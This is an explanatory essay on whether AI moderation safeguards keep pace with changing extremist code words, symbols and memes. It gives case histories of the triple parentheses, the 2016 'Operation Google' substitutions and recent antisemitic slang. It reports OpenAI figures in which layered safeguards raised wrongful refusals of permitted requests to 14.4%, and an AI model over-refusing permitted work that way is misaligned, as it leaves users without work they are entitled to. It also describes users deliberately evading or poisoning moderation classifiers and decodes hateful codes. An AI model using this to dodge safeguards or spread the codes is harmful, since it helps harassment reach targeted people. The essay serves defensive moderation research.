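# Can AI Safeguards Keep Up with Changing Extremist Code Words, Symbols and Memes?

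## Coded language, model safeguards and what keeping pace means

Online extremist groups often use coded expressions, which are words, numbers, emoji, sounds and images that carry a hostile meaning for members and a harmless or obscure one for everyone else. Companies that run AI models and social platforms try to stop hateful material with three kinds of safeguards: refusals trained into models, programs that label content as allowed or not allowed, and people who review doubtful cases. Coded expressions cause trouble for all three because most uses of the same word or number are innocent, and because the groups replace their codes over time, so a safeguard that catches current codes may miss later ones.

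### The terms

The number 88 is among the best-documented codes. White supremacists use it for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, according to *88*, an entry in the hate-symbol database of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil rights organisation. The number appears in tattoos, group names, screen names and greetings. But ham radio operators use it to mean "hugs and kisses", and NASCAR fans buy stickers with the number because several drivers have raced under it. The ADL asks readers to judge every symbol in the database by its context.

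A dog whistle is a coded expression whose ordinary meaning lets the speaker deny the hidden one. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most listeners and "Jewish" to some antisemitic ones. In the paper's account, which follows the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, the speaker sends both a literal message and a signal about what sort of person is speaking. Insiders combine the two to reach the hidden meaning, while outsiders pick up only the literal message. A speaker who uses an invented word can't deny its hidden meaning in the same way, because the word has no ordinary meaning.

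Invented words are common in a cryptolect, the specialised vocabulary of a closed group. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the cryptolects of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. One Incels post advises readers to "gymcel to looksmaxx", meaning to exercise to look better. The advice is harmless, although its wording is a good clue to where the writer spends time. A safeguard that treated the entire cryptolect as hate would flag a lot of harmless talk about exercise.

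Algospeak is wording altered so that people understand it but automated moderation does not, such as "seggs" for "sex" on TikTok. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that algospeak reverses the purpose of older secret languages, which keep other humans out. Its users often want to reach as many people as possible, and many have nothing to do with extremism. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Daniel Klug, co-author of an early academic study of the practice, describes it as a tool for marginalised communities whose posts the platforms suppress.

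The categories overlap. If a member of a closed forum respells a word from the forum's cryptolect to get past a filter, the result is both a coded expression and algospeak.

### Why groups use codes, and why the codes change

One motive for using coded language is to signal belonging. To identify in-group vocabulary, de Kock and colleagues asked expert annotators whether seeing someone use a word in a neutral setting would make them think the person more likely to belong to the community. Another motive is deniability, which the Simon Wiesenthal Center's *Focused Code Guide* calls "the point" of a numeric code, since the user has a ready answer for anyone who asks. A third is evasion. Weimann and Ben Am's survey of far-right material, *Digital Dog Whistles*, traces the adoption of a coded "New Language" to alarm at police searches and at platforms' attempts to remove content. These motives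 can overlap. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, found far-right TikTok accounts that used the same codes to get past moderation and to mark who was in the group and who was not.

The motive for using coded language affects how the vocabulary changes. Words that signal belonging change much as other slang does. Members coin new words and newcomers overuse the old ones, and this would happen even without filters.

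Codes that give people deniability stop working once they are widely exposed. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder while on leave from prison, and his name became a coded appeal to racial fear. Critics soon publicly called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who spoke the name were, on average, extremely conservative in 1988, but that this average quickly became more liberal. By then critics had exposed the code without any automated detection, and it no longer worked as a dog whistle. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) connects such turnover to the "euphemism treadmill", in which each polite substitute takes on the negative associations of the thing it names and has to be replaced. A detector trained on a fixed list of codes therefore becomes outdated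 even when nobody is trying to evade it.

When people are trying to evade a safeguard, its success causes them to change their language. Klug says that once TikTok recognises a respelling, people move to new codes, images or gestures. Changing language to escape detection is called adversarial drift. A faster detector covers more of the changes in ordinary slang, but when users are watching the detector, its speed also gives them a reason to switch sooner, and the posts collected for training become a poorer guide to the posts that come next.

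Disguising a message to evade safeguards can also make it harder for readers to understand. Fillies and colleagues altered twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways, each to five degrees, which gave 700 items. They then asked seven language models to judge whether each item was misinformation and to restore the original words. The models generally did worse at both tasks as the alteration increased, which suggests that writers who disguise their messages more heavily lose more readers. This is indirect evidence about people, because the experiment tested only language models, but the reasoning is plausible. Fillies and colleagues add that understanding depends on shared background, so a community with long exposure to a disguise can follow a heavier one. If so, closed groups can alter their language more than propagandists who want a mass audience.

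### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards can act at several points when a user sends a request to an AI system. The main model may decline the request because its developers trained it to, which is called a trained refusal. An input classifier is a separate model that labels the request before the main model processes it, and an output classifier labels the answer before the user sees it. Either classifier may be a guard model, which is a language model used as a safety classifier, often with a written policy in its prompt. Human reviewers usually check the cases flagged by these automatic safeguards afterwards.

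OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes layered safeguards for image generation. A language model first checks each request and refuses those that violate policy. A second model, which handles both text and images, checks everything that enters the image generator and then the finished picture. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the intent behind a prompt. OpenAI mentions human reviewers in connection with biological misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes similar layers for text. Its classifiers are prompted or specially fine-tuned versions of Claude, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm.

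One layer of safeguards can catch what another missed because each has different evidence. A check on the prompt has only the words, but a hateful symbol may first appear in the finished picture, and a human reviewer may be able to look at the account's history. Layering helps less when nobody at the company has heard of a code. If the layers share training data or a written policy, they will probably all miss it.

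Extra layers of safeguards can also make a system refuse more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested an earlier image generator on conversations that outside testers had written to get around the safeguards. With only prompt and output blocking, 4.5% of the results violated policy and the system refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, violations fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

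### Noticing, interpreting, deciding, acting

A safeguard against coded language depends on people or software doing four separate jobs. The first is to notice that an expression is a code. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the more familiar task of judging a known code. Existing methods can tell "cosmopolitan" the cocktail from "cosmopolitan" the slur because a researcher has already put the word on a list. If a group started using a word that is on no list, those methods would not examine it. People do some of this noticing outside the AI system. Anthropic's staff, for example, monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for new forms of misuse.

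A person or model can recognize that a word is coded without knowing what it means. In one example from de Kock and colleagues, the language model Llama 3.3 translated the incel word for suicide as "forming romantic relationships". A moderator who relied on that translation would have missed a possible emergency.

Even when the meaning of a coded reference is known, someone has to decide whether a particular use breaks a rule. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, describes a Dutch song made with AI that opposed a centre for asylum seekers. The song contained racist caricatures and references to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about migrants displacing white populations. The ICCT's analysts understood the references, but because the references were somewhat implicit, the song did not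 explicitly violate Spotify's terms of service and stayed in the charts. Better detection would not have led to its removal, because the rules did not clearly cover it.

Deciding can also take a long time. The ADL added the "OK" hand sign to its database in 2019. WHYY's *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* reports that users of the fringe message boards 4chan and 8chan had by then been putting the sign in hateful memes for years. In Firstpost's *OK hand gesture, mass killer's bowl-style haircut among 36 new entries*, Oren Segal, who directed the ADL's Center on Extremism, said the organisation had hesitated "because 'OK' has meant just 'OK' for so long." That seems reasonable, since most people who make the sign mean nothing hateful by it and an early listing would have thrown suspicion on them.

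The action that follows need not be removal. Anthropic's options range from adding instructions that steer a reply, to issuing warnings, to closing an account. The ICCT complains that automated detection on platforms often leads straight to removal where a milder step, such as showing a post to fewer people, would be proportionate. It wants trained human moderators to make these judgements, and notes that platforms are cutting them; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed about 800 in Malaysia and the Netherlands in 2024. The ICCT's argument about proportion is good, but its evidence that AI cannot do the work is weaker. It cites a finding that 95% of companies' AI projects fail, which concerns business projects in general, not the accuracy of moderation.

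### Counting the errors

Two numbers describe how well a classifier separates coded hate from everything else. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. Recall is the share of true items that the classifier flags. F1 combines them into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows one classifier applied to three streams of 100,000 posts each. All the numbers are invented. In every stream, the classifier flags 90% of the coded hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

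| | Half the posts are coded hate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded hateful posts | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 45,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Missed | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,500 | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The classifier is equally good in all three columns, but the base rate, the share of posts that really are coded hate, changes. When that share is small, the 5% of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags far outnumber the coded hate it catches. At 1 in 1,000, a human reviewer would open about 56 flagged posts to find one real case. To reach even 50% precision at that rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 1,100.

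Coded expressions are especially vulnerable to this because harmless posts contain the same words. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a lexicon of 19 English words, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet", that gained a derogatory sense and kept their old ones. The words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones, and a plain keyword list flags them whichever sense is meant. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which keyword matching had false-positive rates of up to 76% in telling hate speech from merely offensive language.

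Sasse and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real posts. They tested one of their search pipelines, built on a small Llama model, on two collections and scored the terms it identified as dog whistles. Precision was 14.6% in a Reddit collection where every post contained a dog whistle. In a Twitter collection where about one post in seven contained one, precision was 0.9%, although recall rose from 47% to 60%. The collections differ in other ways too, so the lower share of posts with dog whistles may not explain the entire drop. Sasse and colleagues built the one-in-seven share into their sample. An ordinary feed would contain far fewer dog whistles, so a live platform would be harder.

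A test that consists only of violating material cannot reveal false alarms. For its safety test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI designed prompts to produce forbidden pictures, and it warns that the figures do not represent how often such prompts occur in real traffic. An F1 score combines precision and recall, so it can hide large differences in how models balance the two. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) compared language models on coded wording in Chinese customer reviews and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall at the expense of precision, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. Which model is preferable depends on whether a missed post or a false accusation does more damage, and on how many reviewers are available to check the results.

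### A measure of keeping pace

Precision and recall describe a classifier at one moment. Keeping pace is about time, and two durations are enough for a rough measure. The response delay, D, runs from a code's first spread to a working safeguard against it. It is the sum of three waits:

D = discovery + decision + deployment

Discovery delay includes the time it takes to notice a code and to interpret it. Decision delay is what held up the "OK" sign. Deployment delay is the time it takes to put a decision into effect, which can be long if the system needs retraining. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes this problem for newly coined Chinese words: detecting them requires up-to-date knowledge, but frequent retraining is impractical for online moderation systems. A guard model with a written policy might need only a new line in its prompt, which would shorten the deployment delay but not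 the other two.

The useful life, L, is the time during which a code serves its users before someone exposes it or they drop it. If people use the code evenly throughout its life, the share of uses that occur before the safeguard works is

uncovered share = min(D, L) / L

The minimum is there because a safeguard that arrives after the code is dead has missed everything, and it cannot miss more than that.

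Suppose a code has a useful life of 12 months (all figures here are invented). If its use is spread evenly, a 3-month delay in covering it leaves 25% of that use uncovered, and a 9-month delay leaves 75%. Real use is seldom even, though. A meme that spreads quickly and fades might see 60% of its use in the first three months, 30% in the next six and 10% in the last three. A code that stays in a small forum for most of its life and reaches a wide public only at the end might show the reverse pattern.

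| Invented pattern of use over 12 months | Uncovered if D = 3 months | Uncovered if D = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 75% |
| Concentrated early (60%, 30%, 10%) | 60% | 90% |
| Concentrated late (10%, 30%, 60%) | 10% | 40% |

A nine-month delay misses less of a code's use under the late pattern than a three-month delay does under the early one. To judge how well it is keeping up, a company therefore needs to know when people use the code as well as how long its own response takes. A slow decision about a sign still confined to fringe boards may miss fairly little of its use, but the same delay could miss nearly all the use of a fast-moving meme.

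The formula overstates coverage because it assumes the safeguard catches every use of a code once it is working. If the safeguard has a recall of 80%, 40% of uses of the code with the 3-month delay and even use go uncovered, rather than 25%, because the safeguard misses a fifth of the later uses too. Recall may also fall after launch, since classifiers tend to lose accuracy as language changes.

The formula also treats L as fixed, which is doubtful under adversarial drift. Suppose the company cuts its delay from 9 months to 3, and users respond by abandoning each code after 5 months instead of 12. If use is spread evenly over those 5 months, the uncovered share is 3/5, or 60%. That is lower than the original 75%, but well above the 25% the company might have expected. The company must also find a new code every five months, and users must teach one another a new one just as often.

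Neither duration is easy to observe. Researchers can usually date a code's first spread only after somebody has noticed it, and codes that nobody notices never enter the average, which makes measured delays look shorter than they are. The end of a code's useful life can be just as hard to date. Everyone who studies extremism knows what 88 stands for, so it no longer works as a disguise. It still serves as a badge, though, and the ADL counts it among the most common white supremacist symbols. A code like that was discovered long ago, and the remaining task is to decide, case by case, whether a given 88 belongs to a neo-Nazi or a racing fan.

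## The 2016 codes: triple parentheses and company names for slurs

The triple parentheses began as a sound effect. In 2014 *The Daily Shoah*, an American white supremacist podcast, played an echo when someone on the show mentioned a Jewish name. Other antisemites then represented the sound on social media by putting three pairs of parentheses, also called an "echo", around names. According to ADL's *Echo*, another entry in its hate-symbol database, insiders understand the marks to mean that the person named is Jewish. They read "(((banker)))" as "Jewish banker".

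In *US AND (((THEM)))*, Tuters and Hagen searched an archive of /pol/, 4chan's politics board. The earliest use of the symbol they found was on 2 September 2015, around the surname of the poet Emma Lazarus. It stayed uncommon on the board until June 2016. On Twitter, some antisemites began using it in replies to Jewish journalists in the spring of 2016. Once one user had marked a name, others flooded that person with antisemitic memes and threats of rape and death, according to Mic's *The Neo-Nazi (((Echoes))) Symbol Is Officially Hate Speech*.

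Fleishman and Smith reported in *Coincidence Detector* on a Google Chrome extension that automated the practice, checking web pages against a list of names and putting the parentheses around every match. Users could submit names to add. The extension had 2,473 users, and Engadget's *Google pulls Chrome extension used to target Jewish people* (2016) put the list at 8,768 names. The marks appeared only in the browsers of people who had installed the extension, so websites had nothing to take down. Google removed the extension from its store on the evening of 2 June 2016, the day Fleishman and Smith's article appeared.

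Fleishman and Smith had exposed the symbol itself earlier that week. On 6 June the ADL announced that it was adding the echo to its database. It took years to make the same decision about the "OK" hand sign, and must have found parentheses around a surname an easier case.

### A symbol with several kinds of user

The triple parentheses soon became harder to interpret, because people other than antisemites began using them. Jeffrey Goldberg, a journalist at *The Atlantic* and a frequent target of antisemitic abuse, put them around his own name on Twitter. CBS News' *Neo-Nazis tag (((Jews))) on Twitter as hate speech, politics collide* reports that he admired how LGBT activists had reclaimed the word "queer", and that other Jewish users followed him, partly to make more people aware of the symbol. Thousands of people joined in, and the ADL says this use was much more widespread than the original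 one. Some supporters reversed the parentheses instead. Antisemites then put the reversed form in their own screen names to show that they were not Jewish or were hostile to Jews.

After that, neither form identified an antisemite by itself. The position of the parentheses helped a little, because a user who put them around someone else's name was more suspicious than one who put them around their own. That clue failed for the reversed form, which both sides put around their own names.

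Many other people used the symbol without having heard of the code. Arviv, Hanouna and Tsur (2021), in *It's a Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, took a random tenth of all public tweets from May and June 2016 and found the symbol in 803,539 of them. They had to search their own copy of the data because Twitter's search tool for researchers ignored special characters. From about 7,000 accounts that wrote in English and had used the symbol at least three times, they labelled 1,000 by hand. Only 170 used it hatefully. Another 55 were discussing the hate symbol, and 775 used it in other ways, for instance to draw a hug around a word or to announce that a radio show was live. A rule that flagged all 1,000 accounts would have had a precision of 17%. The labels have no category for people who reclaimed the symbol, so the study can't show how much of the ambiguity came from them.

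To separate the hateful accounts from the rest, Arviv and colleagues trained a classifier built on BERT, a language model. With only an account's own tweets as input, its F1 was 0.61. Adding tweets from the people the account often mentioned, and measures of the account's place in the network, such as its number of connections, raised F1 to 0.80, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 71%. Much of the useful evidence was therefore outside the account's own tweets, and a safeguard that processes one message at a time has even less evidence to use.

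### Operation Google

The second episode began on 19 September 2016, when *Wired* reported that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had built Conversation AI, software that used machine learning to recognise abusive language. Jigsaw's engineers said it was far more accurate than any keyword filter, according to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Google Unit Jigsaw Takes On Online Trolls* (2016). Mic's *4chan's new racist code* reported that a list of substitute words appeared on 4chan on 21 September. The list gave "Google" as a replacement for a slur against Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Yahoo" for Mexicans. "Skittle", for Muslims, came from a tweet two days earlier in which Donald Trump Jr. compared Syrian refugees to a bowl of sweets.

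There is strong evidence that this campaign was a response to Google's announcement. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study that was collecting /pol/ posts at the time, found a thread of 22 September that called for "Operation Google" in response to Google's tool and similar efforts at Twitter. Kantrowitz, in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, found archived posts in which users developed the idea beneath a link about Jigsaw. The timing and the use of Google's name for the best-known substitution also fit this explanation.

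It is less clear whether the campaign was an attempt to escape detection. Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, read the 4chan comments and concluded that the participants at first wanted everyone to know what the words meant. They hoped Conversation AI would learn to treat "Google" as a slur, so that Google would end up censoring its own name. This sabotage depended on the meanings being public. Couts adds that many people then used the words in earnest, and *Mic* describes them as cover for users who wanted to avoid Twitter's abuse team. So people clearly changed their language because of a detector, but this became adversarial drift in the strict sense only when they began using the words to hide. They did all this in response to a magazine article, before the detector had caught any of them.

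Couts thought the sabotage would fail. He said Conversation AI played no part in Google Search and could tell racist uses of "Google" and "Skype" from ordinary ones, but he offered no test of the second claim.

The campaign was brief and, by most measures, small. On 22 September, "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. The burst ended by 26 September, though both words stayed somewhat above their old levels. Use of the slurs they were supposed to replace did not visibly change, so at least on /pol/, the codes added to the vocabulary. On Twitter, *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* tracked five of the campaign's hashtags in a 1% sample of public tweets. The most common one appeared five times among about 3 million tweets on the busiest day, which suggests roughly 500 tweets across the platform. That count leaves out tweets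 that used the code words without a hashtag, so it understates the campaign's reach.

The code was easy to find, since its inventors had posted the list in public, but it was harder to act on. When *Mic* asked Twitter whether it knew about the code and how users should report it, a spokesperson replied with links to the company's abuse policy and to a page about Operation Google on Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet jokes.

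### Two attempts at detection

In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) tried to tell hateful uses of the new words from ordinary ones. They started with six codes they already knew and, from 23 September to 18 October 2016, collected over a million tweets containing them. Removing duplicates and tweets in other languages left about 250,000. They labelled randomly chosen tweets until they had two classes of similar size, 1,048 hateful and 951 benign.

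Magu and colleagues used a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Its only input was which common words each tweet contained, regardless of order. They split the labelled tweets into ten parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other nine. It classified 79.4% of the tweets correctly. It caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets, a recall of 83%, and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 benign ones, so 79% of the tweets it flagged were hateful (its precision).

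This is a decent result for such a simple program, but the balanced sample overstates how well it would work in practice. "Google" and "Skype" are everyday words, and the classifier flagged about a quarter of their harmless uses. If one in 100 tweets containing these words were hateful, then at the same error rates only about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. A platform that removed everything the program flagged would have deleted many ordinary posts about search engines and video calls, which is close to what the saboteurs wanted.

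The terms most strongly associated with hateful tweets included "#MAGA", "#ALTRIGHT" and the triple parentheses, which many people who used "Skype" as a code also used. These terms helped the program identify hateful tweets in the autumn of 2016. A classifier that relied on campaign hashtags would probably have done worse after the election, even if the codes had stayed the same, but Magu and colleagues did not test theirs on later tweets.

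The 2017 study could not find a new code, because every tweet in it contained one of the six known words. Magu and Luo (2018) addressed this problem in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*. They pretended to know only one code, "Skypes", and tried to recover the others from 850 tweets that used it hatefully.

They first narrowed the candidates to nouns, since a code that stands for a group of people has to be a noun. They removed words that are already negative, because "terrorists" would be a confusing code for anyone else. They also removed words that were too general, too specific, or obviously connected to antisemitism.

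The next step relied on the codes being out of place in hateful tweets. Magu and Luo used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program had learned these from news articles, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. In ordinary news, "Skype" and "Yahoo" have little to do with racial hatred, so their embeddings differ from those of the words around them in a hateful tweet. Magu and Luo built a network that linked two words if they occurred in the same tweet, and recorded on each link how far apart the embeddings were. They then ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, which is high for words whose neighbours also score highly. Codes tended to rank high because users often packed several into one tweet.

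For comparison, Magu and Luo ranked the same vocabulary by word frequency. A moderator working from the top down would have reached every code in the table sooner with the network ranking.

| Code word | Rank by frequency | Rank in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 1 |
| Skittle | 23 | 2 |
| Yahoo | 67 | 3 |
| Car salesman | 232 | 4 |
| Bing | 195 | 22 |
| Pepe | 137 | 30 |
| Butterfly | 459 | 215 |

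Magu and Luo also searched the network for a tightly connected group of words, which would spare a moderator from reading a long list. The best group had ten words. Six belonged to five of the codes, with "car" and "salesman" counted separately, and the other four were "blind", "don", "commie" and "youtube". "Pepe" and "butterfly" were missing. Three more codes were not in the network at all, because the news embeddings had no entry for them. This is a serious gap, since newly invented words will usually have no entry either, so the method suits borrowed words much better than the coinages that fill a cryptolect.

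The method also needed someone to know one code, pick out 850 hateful uses of it and discard some of the unsuitable words by hand. The codes came from one published list, which is probably why so many of them appeared in the same tweets. A code that spread alone would not appear alongside the others in this way. Magu and Luo did not expect to find any code in the data that people had not already identified. They showed that the method could recover known codes, which is a reasonable first test, but journalists had published the main ones two years earlier. Later researchers have looked for codes that are on no list.

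### After the exposure

People kept using the triple parentheses after the press exposed them. On /pol/ they became common in June 2016, the same month as the press coverage, and soon appeared in almost 1% of posts. They remained popular until January 2019, when Tuters and Hagen stopped counting. The coverage may have caused some of that rise, but it coincided with a presidential campaign and a large counter-protest, and the counts cannot separate the effects of the three. In the autumn of 2016 The Forward relayed reports that racists had moved on from the parentheses to "Skypes", but the parentheses were still common on /pol/.

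Early users put triple parentheses around the names of particular people, but by 2019 the most common content was "they" (84,303 uses), followed by "them" (43,664). The surname of the financier George Soros had 1,841 uses. The symbol had come to refer to a vague hidden enemy, as in old antisemitic conspiracy theories, but loosely enough to be used in a post about the flat Earth. A safeguard trained to look for parentheses around surnames would have missed most of these uses.

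This persistence seems unusual for 4chan. *On the Vernacular Language Games of an Antagonistic Online Subculture* (2021), which tracked changes in the site's vocabulary from 2012 to 2020, reports that expressions there typically lose popularity once outsiders adopt them. Perhaps the parentheses lasted because they were useful as grammar. Users could put them around any word, so they could change the target without needing a new form.

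The later history of the company names is harder to follow. Magu and colleagues found that coded hate on Twitter peaked around 4 October 2016, more than a week after the burst on /pol/ had ended. They found no new terms in the accounts that used the codes most, and took this as a sign that new codes enter the vocabulary slowly. Their data covered less than four weeks, so this is thin evidence. In 2021 CTech's *Skypes, Skittles, and Yahoos*, an article about the survey *Digital Dog Whistles*, still presented the substitutions as a new trend. The words had also become stock examples for researchers; *Linguistic Patterns for Code Word Resilient Hate Speech Identification* uses "skypes, googles, bing, yahoos" to explain what a code word is. Neither description shows how often people were still using the codes, and a word can keep appearing in research papers long after its users have dropped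 it. The tactic certainly survived. Eight years after Operation Google, GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, reported "Substitution" as a new form of implicit hate speech.

The two episodes are therefore better evidence of how fast people can launch a code than of how fast they replace one. A few 4chan users produced a whole list in two or three days. There is no good evidence in either case that a new code drove out an old one. Both codes are famous partly because they were so conspicuous, and codes that attracted less attention in the same months might have disappeared much sooner.

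Even the response delay for the triple parentheses depends on the starting point. The ADL listed the symbol about two years after its use on the podcast, nine months after its first appearance on /pol/, and at most a few months after the harassment of journalists on Twitter. The shortest delay is the most relevant to Twitter's moderators, but anyone hoping to warn them in advance would have had to listen to the podcast or read /pol/.

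## Four terms traced from fringe forums to mainstream platforms

Reading boards such as /pol/ for advance warning is worthwhile only if their vocabulary tends to reach larger platforms, and does so slowly enough for somebody to act. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), published in August by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism, provides evidence on both points. It traces four terms that travelled different distances from the forums where they began. Benzoni uses "lexical laundering" to mean the process by which a fringe word enters general use but keeps its hostile meaning for insiders, who can deny that meaning more easily as the word spreads.

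### How ISD gathered its posts

Between September 2025 and March 2026, ISD searched more than 15 platforms and forums, including 4chan, X, YouTube, Reddit and Telegram, for about 1,000 keywords. Only 30 to 50% of the matching posts were relevant, so ISD ran every match through a purpose-built language-model classifier and kept the roughly 305,000 posts the classifier labelled antisemitic. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.87 on hand-coded samples. If its precision was about the same, some 40,000 of those posts were wrongly labelled.

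The score would probably be lower on an ordinary feed, where antisemitic posts are much rarer than among the keyword matches. Posts whose only code was missing from the keyword list never reached the classifier.

The classifier used the working definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) explains that critics think some of the definition's examples about Israel blur the line between hostility to Jews and legitimate criticism of Israeli policy. The main alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, puts more weight on context and the speaker's intent. It also has critics, and it is hard to automate because a post's text seldom reveals intent. The choice of definition affects ISD's totals, which include what ISD calls anti-Zionist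 antisemitism. It matters less for the four terms, since Holocaust denial and claims of a Jewish plot to weaken everyone else are antisemitic under either definition.

About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan. Because of export limits, ISD kept only 20% of what it collected there, and Benzoni estimates the true share at closer to 60%. Multiplying the 4chan posts by five without adjusting the others gives roughly that figure. But ISD also kept only 20% of the posts from several other large sources. If half of the non-4chan posts came from such sources, 4chan's share would be about 36%. So 60% looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate, though 4chan would still be the largest single source.

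The histories of the individual terms are less well documented. Benzoni's monthly charts for two of them start in 2023 or earlier, long before the collection began, and Benzoni doesn't explain where the older counts came from.

### How far each term travelled

The term that spread least is a homophobic slur that 4chan users attach as a suffix to other words, including words for Jews and Zionists. Nearly three-quarters of the antisemitic uses in ISD's data were on 4chan, while Gab, 8kun and Telegram together had just over 1,000. The suffix never gained a second, milder meaning for casual users, and Benzoni argues that it didn't spread further because nobody could pass it off as harmless slang. This is plausible, but a raw slur is also easy to filter, so blocklists may have kept it off the larger platforms. The counts don't show whether users avoided the suffix or moderation blocked it.

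Hatred sometimes stays on large platforms even when it is expressed openly. In *Decoding antisemitism online*, Becker, Blatter and Stanevich studied more than 11,000 YouTube comments on British news coverage in the days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They classed an average of 36 to 38% as antisemitic, compared with the usual 15 to 25%, and many of these comments openly celebrated the killing. After a gunman murdered two embassy staff at a Jewish museum in Washington in May 2025, antisemitic comments relied more on conspiracy theories, irony and mockery. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different sets of news channels, but it suggests that how openly people write depends a good deal on the event.

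Holocaust deniers use the invented number "gorillion" in the phrase "six gorillion" to mock the figure of six million murdered Jews. Use of the word on forums was fairly steady for years. It then rose sharply on X from October 2023, as the war in Gaza unfolded, but stayed largely flat on 4chan. The timing suggests that the war triggered the rise, though Benzoni does not identify any accounts or communities that spread the word. Without the "six", an outsider may think "gorillion" is just a silly way of saying "a huge number". Benzoni gives no evidence that many people write it innocently, so those who misunderstand the word may mostly be readers rather than people who use it.

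"Goyslop" began on 4chan as shorthand for a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites push unhealthy processed food to weaken the population. "Goy" is a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. The term stayed almost entirely on forums through 2023, and its use surged from late 2025, mainly on X. ISD had started collecting data that September, so better data may account for part of the increase.

Health and wellness creators brought "goyslop" to a wider audience. Benzoni thinks the Make America Healthy Again movement was receptive because it already described processed food and seed oils as things elites inflict on the public. One creator used the word in 37 videos in six months, and one of that creator's posts drew 205,000 engagements. Some users still explain the claim about Jews to newcomers, while others just mean junk food and seem to know little about the theory. When reporters asked James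 Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, why he had applied the word to school meals, he first claimed ignorance and then said he had used it "because it was funny". He denies being antisemitic.

On X, people now also apply "goyslop" to reality television, streaming and gambling apps. Benzoni sees this as an extension of the old claim that Jews control the media. Insiders may mean it that way, but a casual user could equally have learned the word as a general term for rubbish. One X user complained that the word had become so popular with outsiders that it had lost its original meaning.

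The suffix "-maxxing" spread furthest. It came from incel forums, where "looksmaxxing" reflected a fatalistic belief that appearance decides a man's romantic and social success. Influencers turned it into cheerful self-improvement talk, and many TikTok users now don't know its origin. Google searches for "maxxing" were negligible until 2023 and peaked in early 2026, although searches measure curiosity better than use.

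Once the suffix was ordinary, extremists attached it to their own targets, as in "jewmaxxing". Two organisations that monitor antisemitism define that word differently. Benzoni defines it as the claim that Western media have a Jewish bias. *From Red-Pilled to Jew-Pilled*, by the American campaign group Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, defines it as acting out supposed Jewish traits such as greed, and adds that some Jewish users have adopted it, jokingly or proudly, to mean taking a fuller part in Jewish life. The Alliance counted about 3,200 mentions between January 2023 and June 2026, or two to three a day, so the word is rare even though the suffix is widespread.

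### How newcomers learn the hidden meaning

Casual users can repeat a word without learning what insiders mean by it, unless someone explains. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Weinberg, Levy and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in two Reddit communities devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that runs the world. They searched about 1.26 million posts from December 2017 to September 2018 for two kinds of terms. Explicit terms were slurs and direct references such as "Jew" or "Zionist". Implicit terms, such as "globalist" and "Rothschild", often appear in antisemitic stories but don't mention Jews directly.

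Explicit terms appeared in 0.66% of posts and implicit terms in 8.6%. About 7% of users wrote something explicit, and another 28% used only implicit terms. The two kinds of terms appeared together far more often than chance would predict. Of the posts with an explicit term, 54% also contained an implicit one, compared with 8% of the other posts. Weinberg and colleagues compare the posts that combine both to a Rosetta stone, because readers who have seen them can work out who "the cabal" is supposed to be in other posts.

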